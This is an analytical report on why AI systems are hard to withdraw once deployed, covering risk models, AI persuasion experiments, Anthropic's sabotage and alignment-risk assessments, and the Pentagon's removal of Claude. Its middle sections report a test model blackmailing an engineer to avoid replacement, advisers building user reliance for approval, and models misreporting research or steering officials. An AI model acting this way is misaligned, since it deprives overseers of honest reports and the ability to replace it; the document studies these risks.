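| Decision | What deployers give up by refusing | Highest *p* they accept if they bear all of *L* | Highest *p* they accept if they bear a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
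| Release the system | 20 | 2% | 20% |
| Keep it before anyone depends on it | 20 | 2% | 20% |
| Keep it once they depend on it | 70 | 7% | 70% |

When the true risk is 10 per cent, these deployers release the system without persuasion or dependence, because they expect to gain 20 and lose 10. Once they depend on it, keeping it leaves them 60 better off on average. Everyone else expects to lose 90, so people as a whole are 30 worse off on average. The managers have their facts and arithmetic right, and their decision passes the full-information test.

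At 5 per cent, keeping the system produces a net gain of 20, because the deployers are 65 better off and others expect to lose 45. A regulator who cared about everyone equally would let it stay. The loss from giving up the system is real, even if the company should never have let that loss grow so large.

Carlsmith's comparison with climate change fits deployers in this position, since carbon emitters do not bear most of the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that, across whole economies, companies adopt a risky technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm. Companies may also adopt it first in the wrong places. For instance, a social media company could profit from AI that harms democracy by spreading disinformation.

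The less of the loss deployers would bear, the less a system needs to deceive them. A system trying to stay in use would seldom have to lie to people who would tolerate a 70 per cent chance of disaster. One tenth is probably too low an estimate of the deployers' share if the disaster would kill them.

### Withholding, withdrawal and internal use

In the first version of the example, deployers who estimated the danger at between 2 and 7 per cent would refuse to release the system, but would also refuse to withdraw it once they depended on it. Withdrawing a system is therefore harder than withholding it, even for people who reason perfectly and see the same evidence both times.

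The cost of installing a system widens the gap. Deployers count that cost before they commit, but afterwards they have spent the money whatever they decide. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI while it is improving quickly, treats this sunk cost as the reason that immediate deployment is irreversible. If installation costs 10, the deployers in the example will release the system only below 1 per cent but will keep it at anything up to 7 per cent.

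A developer can reach the higher limit before the public has seen the system. Suppose its engineers have worked with a new model for months, so that the company would lose 70 by giving it up. A public launch would bring in another 20. Testers put the danger at 5 per cent for either use, with a possible loss of 1000, so the expected loss is 50 in each case. On the same evidence, the company cancels the launch but keeps using the model in-house. Outsiders see only that it has withheld a risky system. Cancelling the launch helps a great deal against misuse by customers, but very little against a system that might tamper with its developer's own code.

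### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem of timing in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that writers on responsible innovation cite this "dilemma of control" far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

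*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but change is difficult because so many other things have developed around the car. In the model's terms, deployers start with a poor estimate of *p* and a low *C* and end with a good estimate and a high *C*, so they are least able to act on the danger once they understand it.

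Collingridge called a technology entrenched when changing it would mean changing many others. He used the term "hedging circle" for one way planners can cause this without intending to. Energy planners, afraid of shortages, assume that demand will grow and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast appears correct. A company that expects its staff to need an AI system, and so stops hiring people who can work without one, could create that need in the same way.

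Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless, so he advised choosing technologies whose faults people can discover and correct quickly and cheaply. He admitted that this flexibility is expensive. Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge ruled out. Croy also thinks that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For example, people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the petrol car.

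Croy's middle ground seems right for many risks from AI, because developers test their systems before release and learn something from the results. It is less reassuring about the systems that worry Carlsmith, which pass their tests and cause trouble later. Deployers of those systems may know almost as little at launch as carmakers did in 1908.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists call the value of being free to decide later quasi-option value, and credit the idea to papers that Arrow and Fisher and, separately, Henry published in 1974. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Clearing is permanent, and nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. If it turns out to be valuable, keeping it yields 320 and clearing it later yields 140. If it is worth little, clearing it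 later still yields 140, but keeping it yields only 60. Waiting lets the government choose the better option in either case, a choice it loses if it clears the forest now.

The same reasoning applies to the AI system in the example. The deployers' estimate of 1 per cent might combine a 90 per cent chance that the system is harmless with a 10 per cent chance that it belongs to a type that causes disaster one time in ten. They could learn which type they have from a study. If they release now and cannot reverse it, they gain 20 and expect to lose 10, a net gain of 10. If they wait for the study, they hold back the dangerous type and have a 90 per cent chance of gaining 20 from a harmless one, an expected gain of 18. Being able to refuse is therefore worth 8, and waiting is better if they lose less than that from the delay. An irreversible release can therefore pass the simple test of *B* >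 *pL* and still be a mistake.

Economists have measured this extra value in few real cases. The OECD reports that in a study of Costa Rican forests, it mattered much less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly.

Dependence on a system can take away the deployers' real option to withdraw it, even if they keep every formal right to do so. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* describes a pilot project as a way to learn about a system for a limited cost before committing to it, but repeats a warning from Adner and Levinthal (2004) that not every decision taken in steps is a real option. To have a real option, the company must have a credible right to choose later, its possible losses must be limited, and the later choice must be meaningful. If a company calls its first year with a system a pilot but cannot pay its staff without the system by the tenth month, the later choice is not meaningful.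 If the system could cause a catastrophe, the company's possible losses are not limited either.

Waiting is also worthless if nothing can be learned in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone went ahead. Gans instead assumes that the harms of AI come to light only through use, and faster the more widely people use it. The case for early adoption then depends heavily on whether it can be reversed. If each of his two periods has a benefit of 20 and a possible loss of 1000, and the periods count equally, full adoption at the start is justified up to a risk of about 4 per cent if it is reversible. If it is irreversible, the limit is about 1 per cent, and at somewhat higher risks a smaller start is better.

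Gans mostly considers harms that society can survive and learn from, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for learning through use is weak where society might not survive the first bad outcome. Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that society learns simply as time passes, and that some users will be unable to stop using the technology after a disaster. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. They find that adoption should begin slowly and speed up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. They also find that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly, because the possible damage grows with it and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the gains to come.

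Both kinds of learning probably matter for AI. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine them and allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however many people use the technology. They also consider a developer who may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. Capping how fast the developer may expand, and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in, preserves the option to stop later. They prove that under these conditions such a cap gives society the best guarantee against the worst case.

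Before release, the value of waiting for better evidence favours keeping a system in the laboratory, but after release it can favour keeping the system in use. Deployers can't recover the loss from withdrawal, *C*, so they have a reason to delay until they are sure. Suppose they believe the danger is 8 per cent, just over their limit of 7, and the next audit is equally likely to lower that figure to 4 or raise it to 12. If they withdraw the system now, they lose 70. If they wait, they will either keep it, with an expected loss of 40, or withdraw it and lose 70, which averages 55. Waiting therefore reduces their expected loss by 15, minus whatever harm the system may do before the audit. The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where delay avoids irrecoverable spending but lets warming continue.

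### What the model leaves out

The model treats the deployers as one person, as Carlsmith's does, and leaves out rivals who might release a similar system anyway. It also treats the decision to keep a system as final. Managers who expect to replace the system next year anyway only postpone *C* by waiting, so for them the true limit is closer to *B*/*L*. Persuasion can also change more than *p*, because a system could lead its deployers to overestimate *B* or *C*.

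Collingridge would have rejected this calculation, because he held that people who make early decisions about a technology do so in ignorance and have no probabilities to multiply. Croy replies that complete ignorance gives no reason to prefer any course, including a cautious one, so anyone who recommends caution must be relying on some estimate, however rough. For AI systems the estimate may be very rough. If the deployers' honest range for *p* runs from 1 to 15 per cent, the limits of 2 and 7 per cent cannot settle the decision by themselves. It will depend on who chooses the value of *p* and what that person would like it to be.

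The model's most serious omission is motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether one welcomes the conclusion. The model treats belief as separate from the losses a withdrawal would cause, but people who would suffer those losses have a reason to believe that withdrawal is unnecessary, so dependence distorts *p* as well as raising the limit. They might ask for a second test after a bad result but not after a good one, or call a worrying incident a fluke. If the evidence supports an estimate of 10 per cent, managers who could give up the system without loss have little to gain by believing otherwise. Managers who depend on it would like a lower number, and reducing the estimate to 6 per cent would be enough to let them keep the system.

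Their decision would then fail the full-information test even though the system had done nothing except be useful. A system that tried to mislead its deployers would also be more likely to succeed if they already wanted to believe it.

Collingridge saw something similar in earlier technologies. As Genus and Stirling summarise him, scientific experts tend to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commission their work, and supporters of an entrenched technology can avoid criticism when nobody independent examines it. He added that competition narrows the range of options and weakens critical judgement, because rivals focus on improving the same technology and stop looking for others. These observations about institutions do not establish how far reliance on a system shifts anyone's estimate of its danger. Reliance could also make people more careful. A hospital whose patients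 would die if its system failed has strong reason to look for faults, but a company has much less reason to check whether it is wrong if most of the harm would fall on strangers.

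## What is known about AI systems swaying the people who decide

In short text conversations, current AI systems change people's minds more effectively than trained human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Several of the researchers work for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team published the results as a preprint in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

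### Persuading strangers

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers told the AI persuaders to focus on giving information, because that had worked best in earlier research.

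The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group persuaded people compared with the control, and how much more the AI persuaded them.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
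| Professional canvassers | 19 staff of a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves and did an average of eight hours of paid research. Later, 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

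Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Both human and AI persuaders changed people's minds more when they made more claims. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and making more of them hardly raised participants' suspicion.

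In the fourth experiment, an AI model and 18 canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control, and the canvassers by 7 pence.

These effects had faded when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

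### Voters and release committees

These participants spent 15 minutes alone with a stranger, discussing something they did not have to decide, whereas a committee deciding whether to release an AI system can question colleagues, ask for another test and postpone the decision until someone has checked a claim. Its members also know much more about the subject. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points) than among less-informed ones (7.0 points). Hackenburg and colleagues add that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts. For a release committee, these might include safety researchers its members work with.

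Researchers also told the models which positions to argue for, so the experiments measure how well a model can persuade when told to. They do not show whether a model would ever argue for its own release without such instructions.

Points on an agreement scale also do not translate into changes in *p*, the deployers' estimate of the danger. The importance of persuasive skill depends on how close *p* already is to the level at which the deployers would change their decision.

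The experiments may understate the risk in one respect. Developers' staff can talk to a model every day for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect. They warn that misaligned systems could use persuasion on their auditors, but none of their experiments tested this.

### Tests of steering decision-makers

In 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran sabotage evaluations in which volunteers played decision-makers at a fictional company. They took advice from a model instructed to steer them towards the wrong choice without arousing suspicion. Pushier versions of the model changed more decisions but also made people more suspicious. Anthropic concluded that minimal precautions were enough for its models at the time, which are now several generations old.

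Later tests covered more kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes investigations of the model's ability to sabotage, its awareness of being tested, and its sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model could affect a release decision without planning to, for instance by agreeing with a manager who hopes that a worrying test result is a fluke.

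Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, discusses "decision sabotage" in major governments, in which a model would shape the information and ideas that reach important officials to influence government actions in its own interests. The model would have to choose what to show officials and their advisers over many conversations without making the pattern obvious. Anthropic thinks governments account for most of the sabotage risk that remains outside AI developers.

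Anthropic is confident mainly because it found no consistent goal that would lead the model to try to steer a government, and because an occasional lapse would not be enough to do so. The evidence from government use is thin. Anthropic ran only "a few very lightweight assessments" of whether the model would behave differently in that setting, and it has a limited view of what governments do with its models. It also relied on governments being cautious about new technology. Anthropic would consider this part of its assessment open to doubt if it learned that a major government using Claude relied on any language model heavily enough for that model to influence high-stakes decisions.

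Inside a developer, a model could misreport research results in small ways that add up, until staff trust a safeguard that the model can later exploit. This would affect release decisions more directly, because managers rely on such results to make them. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. Part of the evidence came from models that its researchers had trained to misbehave. Models trained to lie about certain subjects usually admitted it when pressed. Another model, given a hidden objective, readily confessed until the researchers gave it intensive further training not to.

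The experiments with dishonest models are reassuring about clumsy deception, but most of those models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and such experiments are least likely to resemble a model that hides its aims well. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle avoid any action that might expose it, even for months after release, but thinks earlier failures would probably have given some warning.

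Anthropic's estimates of the overall risk from misaligned models have risen. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible for the models then in use, and the February report reached much the same conclusion for Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) included harmful influence on decision-making among the threats. It rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, as very low but higher than for earlier models. By August the rating was "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic attributed that last change to recent cybersecurity incidents, so it does not indicate that models had become better at influencing decisions.

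### Pleas and threats

In some tests, models have openly tried to change a decision about their own future. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a scenario in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When it had many options, it tended to plead with the people in charge, for instance by email. When its only options were blackmail or accepting replacement, it often threatened to reveal the affair, and it did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic later found similar behaviour in models from other developers.

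The scenario shows what a cornered model may try, but not whether it would work, because the engineer and the managers were fictional. Such a threat would show real managers that the system was dangerous, which would give them a strong reason to withdraw it, though they might still give in if the secret were damaging enough. Pleas are less risky for the model because a polite request to stay in use need not alarm anyone.

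### When reliance grows with use

People who work with an AI system every day may gradually stop checking what it tells them. Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. The driver still has the same goals but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

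Oberman, of McGill University, models an adviser that can only talk. His result is theoretical, and he did not measure reliance in real users. He writes *ε* for the share of a user's behaviour that follows the advice, from 0 to 1, and assumes that it changes from one round of conversation to the next as follows:

*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ)

Here *η* is how much the adviser's latest message builds reliance, and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. The factor 1 − *ε*ₜ makes each message less effective as reliance grows. If *η* is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, two messages raise it from 0 to 0.10 and then to 0.19. If reliance also fades at a rate of 0.1, repeated messages bring it to 0.5, where it stays.

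In each round, the adviser can either give its most helpful answer or send a message that builds reliance, for example by flattering the user. Its reward is the user's approval. The message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it gets *c* less approval in that round. But users who rely on the adviser question it less and rate the same answer higher, so each unit of added reliance brings *α* more approval in every later round.

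Whether the exchange pays depends on how much the adviser values the future. Let *γ* be the value of approval in the next round relative to the same approval now. If the user starts with no reliance and nothing fades, one message that builds reliance raises later approval by *αη* per round. Over an endless series of rounds, that is worth *αηγ*/(1 − *γ*). This is greater than the cost *c* when

*γ* > *c*/(*αη* + *c*)

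In Oberman's main example, *α* is 1, *c* is 0.1 and *η* is 0.01, which puts the threshold for *γ* at about 0.91. An adviser with a *γ* of 0.90 would always give plain answers. With a *γ* of 0.95, it would build reliance until about 47 per cent of the user's behaviour followed its advice, then go back to plain answers. With a *γ* of 0.99, it would keep building reliance until the share reached about 90 per cent.

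The length of the relationship matters in the same way. Suppose *γ* is 0.95, but the user's reliance returns to zero after every session. In a session of 15 rounds, a message that builds reliance in the first round can raise approval in the 14 that follow. The extra approval is worth about 0.097, just less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message, so the adviser never sends one. With a sixteenth round, the extra approval is worth about 0.102, and the best strategy includes building reliance. The adviser and its reward are the same in both cases, and it needs no hidden goal, because approval alone makes the strategy worthwhile.

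A safety check made only at deployment would miss this. Testers might correctly find that users currently ignore the adviser, and that no single message can change their behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. Every later message would pass the same test, because the limit rises with reliance. Oberman proves that the initial level of reliance cannot by itself guarantee that users will keep control. Any useful guarantee must also account for how long the relationship will last and how much the adviser values later approval.

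Under this model, an AI system's influence over a developer's release decisions could grow unnoticed. A safety team that uses an AI system to summarise test results might check every summary in the first month and one in twenty a year later. If the summaries then became too favourable, the team would be less likely to notice, even though its members were as careful and well-meaning as before.

The model covers only one user and reduces reliance to a single number, although people may trust a system about code and distrust it about safety. It assumes that reliance grows however bad the advice is, which suits a worst-case analysis but ignores users who become wary after a mistake. It also leaves out people who use advice to make a different plan of their own, such as a driver who guesses from the suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. Safety researchers often use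 an AI system's output in this way. Studies would need to measure how quickly their reliance grows and whether it brings a system more approval.

A recent case shows that an early check can miss behaviour that appears only in longer use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review for signs of misalignment before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use by staff. Anthropic had found long-running tasks hard to test in that time. Growing reliance did not cause this failure, but a longer review before release would not solve Oberman's problem if reliance kept growing afterwards.

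### Groups, mixed evidence and suspicion

Release committees have defences that Oberman's lone user lacks. A system would have to mislead several people in the same direction, and one stubborn sceptic could demand another test. Its claims would also have to fit evidence from several sources. To assess Opus 4.6, Anthropic combined simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of its use inside and outside the company, and tests by outsiders. Bowman and colleagues published two reviews with their assessment, one internal and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

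The people involved also expect deception. A major part of the argument in Anthropic's February report is about whether Opus 4.6 could have fooled its testers. A committee that expects deception will give little weight to a system's assurances that it is safe. But suspicion may protect people less once they are in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

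Critics can reply that the separate sources of evidence increasingly rely on AI systems. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi described that model as "built with and mostly evaluated by Claude". According to Anthropic's February report, the company checked whether its training tasks might encourage a model to seek power by giving Claude Opus 4.5 detailed information about each task and asking it to score the danger from 0 to 100. The scoring failed for a few tasks, and none of the others received more than 18. Anthropic then used the scores as part of its case that Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, was unlikely to have dangerous goals.

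The company had a practical reason to use the older model's scores, since it knew of no clear definition that its staff could have checked the tasks against. But if the older model had a blind spot or was biased towards its successor, the resulting errors would affect the assessment. Reports that all depend on the same model, or on closely related ones, provide less independent evidence than they appear to. The problem grows as AI systems carry out more of the safety research.

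A committee deciding on a release can have staff redo an AI system's analysis by other means. Anthropic says that its case would be in doubt if models did nearly all the important work in a critical safety function and no human experts reviewed that work closely enough to spot serious problems. The danger is greatest where people could check but no longer do. Persuasion then combines with dependence, because the committee believes a misleading report partly because it has come to need the system that wrote it.

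Neither the persuasion experiments nor Anthropic's assessments document a model changing a real release decision through persuasion. The case of Google engineer Blake Lemoine comes closer than any of the laboratory tests, because his job was to examine LaMDA and the model persuaded him that it was sentient. But Burtell and Woodside report that his supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave, after which he made it public.

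Anthropic also recently withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities, and Axios reported in August that the company had no plan to release a model known as Model 2, which appeared to be even more powerful. These decisions show that a company can still refuse to release a model publicly, but they would be evidence that it can resist persuasion by a model only if the models had tried to get themselves released.

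Pleas and threats leave messages that someone can later point to. Successful manipulation would be much harder to document, because the people who approved the release would believe they had followed the evidence.

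## What happened when systems in daily use were withdrawn

In March 2026 the United States Department of Defense ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude models within six months. At the time, analysts were relying on Claude to sort intelligence in a war with Iran. The Department said in October that it had stopped using Claude, about a month late, after some staff had stalled and two courts had reached opposite conclusions. Companies and governments have also withdrawn AI systems from public use, some after a few days and others after more than a year.

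These cases are hard to compare because people ordered the withdrawals for different reasons and the users had different alternatives. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms, and nobody at the Pentagon claimed that Claude was misaligned. The case therefore shows how disruptive it is to remove a system, but not whether officials would remove one they believed to be dangerous.

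### The order to drop Claude

The military had used Claude for one to two years. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard one of the resulting cases, wrote that use began in 2024. Anthropic's petition to the same court gives March 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That date refers to use under a policy written for government customers, so both dates could be right.

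Manson and Eastland reported in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that, until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Claude also ran inside Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. The Department met Emerson's two conditions for dependence: it valued Claude's work and could not easily get it elsewhere.

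From September 2025 the Department of Defense insisted that it be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic* reports that officials threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to adapt its model to military needs, or to declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally kept for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. These threats were inconsistent, because the military could not both badly need Claude and be better off without it.

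Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the label, announcing it and a six-month phase-out on social media on 27 February. The appeals court's opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), gives the formal steps. Hegseth made the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email on 4 March. On 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Because the order came in stages, news reports date it to February or March and the deadline to August or September. Six months from the announcement ended in late August, and 180 days from the removal order ended on 2 September.

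### Estimates from minutes to 18 months

Officials knew beforehand that cutting off Anthropic would be hard. In mid-February, a senior official told Axios that the Department would need "an orderly replacement" if it did so, and another said the company would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

The model itself was easy to replace. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the time needed at minutes, and a source close to Palantir called the job simple. But Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products. Joe Saunders, who runs the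 government contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest estimate. He told Reuters, in a story carried by Air Force Times, that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

The estimates differ so much because they are for different tasks. Anyone with access can install a model in minutes, but a replacement for Claude had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

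Engineers then had to rebuild what they had built around Claude. Reuters' sources said that Maven contained many prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to choose another model and rewrite parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the Department stood to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, as saying on television that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop".

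People also had to unlearn habits. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to machines. Operators who have worked with one model for months learn which of its answers need checking. She worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. The staff who had built the most elaborate workflows were the most exposed, and they were also getting the most out of the system.

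Besides the switching cost, the Department lost whatever Claude did better than its replacements. One official said staff had gone back to querying large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. An IT contractor called Claude the best model available and said Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These are opinions from people who liked the tool and disliked the order, and none of them offered measurements. Another senior official was less sympathetic and said developers should not have relied on a single tool.

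### Slow compliance

Some parts of the military obeyed at once. The Marine Corps said on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Elsewhere, staff obeyed because, as one official told Reuters, "no one wants to end their career over this". But a Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

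That bet was sensible for anyone who thought the order might not last. A manager who moved quickly would do all the work of switching and might have to do it again to come back, while one who waited might never have to switch. Contractors likewise had to choose between committing to OpenAI, Google or xAI and dismantling their Claude systems in a way that would let them return quickly. In this case, wanting to keep the option open was a reason to leave the system in place.

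The war gave commanders a stronger reason to wait. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. Manson and Eastland reported on 5 March that a defence official called the supply-chain label, which formally declared Claude a significant risk to the Department's systems, "effective immediately", while a person familiar with the matter said the military was still using Claude against Iran.

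*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Pentagon's technology chief as saying that 90 per cent of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic by 10 September, a week after the 180 days ran out. The figure comes from the office in charge of the removal, not from an independent audit, and the remaining tenth may have been the hardest to move. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that at the end of September Claude was still helping with research, intelligence and operations against Iran. When the BBC asked about this, the Department answered on Monday 5 October that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". In the BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, Kahn took the delay as evidence that such systems "are not just plug and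 play".

The removal took seven months from the order of 6 March. That is about half the time Saunders estimated for certification, perhaps because the Department began lining up other suppliers immediately. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and contracts with Google and xAI followed.

The replacement did not fully settle the original dispute. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hastily added safeguards against surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff.

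Officials have been less categorical since October. On 20 November an interviewer from the business channel CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He did not rule out other uses, such as office work or cyber defence.

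Cyber defence is a plausible exception. Michael, the official who argued hardest for excluding Anthropic, treated its least replaceable product as a separate matter. In May he had described Mythos, the company's model for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos models throughout the dispute.

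### Two courts, two answers

For most of those seven months, nobody using Claude could be sure that the order would stand. The government had issued two designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a contained financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

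Lin struck down the first designation on 27 August, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second by two votes to one. Ten days later the Department announced that it had stopped using Claude. The timing suggests that the ruling ended hope of a reprieve, but the Department may simply have finished the technical work by then.

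The second ruling was based partly on the military's dependence on Anthropic. In a memorandum for Hegseth, Michael had pointed out that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever.

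Hegseth's department feared relying on a supplier that might refuse it, so its dependence gave it a reason to leave while also making it harder to leave. This fits the earlier point that whoever controls access to an obedient model has power over its users. The case is also not an example of a system resisting its own removal, since Claude did the same work for people who wanted to keep it and people who wanted it removed.

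The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, as she thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor who openly enforces its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported the government's opposition in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to hear it. The exclusion was still in force then.

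The withdrawal of Claude did not last in the rest of the government. In February the administration had told federal agencies in general to stop using Anthropic's technology, but on 27 October the company announced a wider agreement to sell to federal, state and local bodies at a 40 per cent discount. By then the Pentagon's withdrawal had lasted eight months as policy.

### What seven months means for a dangerous system

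Several features of the Pentagon case probably make withdrawal look harder than it usually is. Few organisations need security approval for every change of software, and few change software during a war. Many of the users also thought the order was foolish. If they had believed that Claude might work against them, they might have stopped using it sooner and complained less about Excel.

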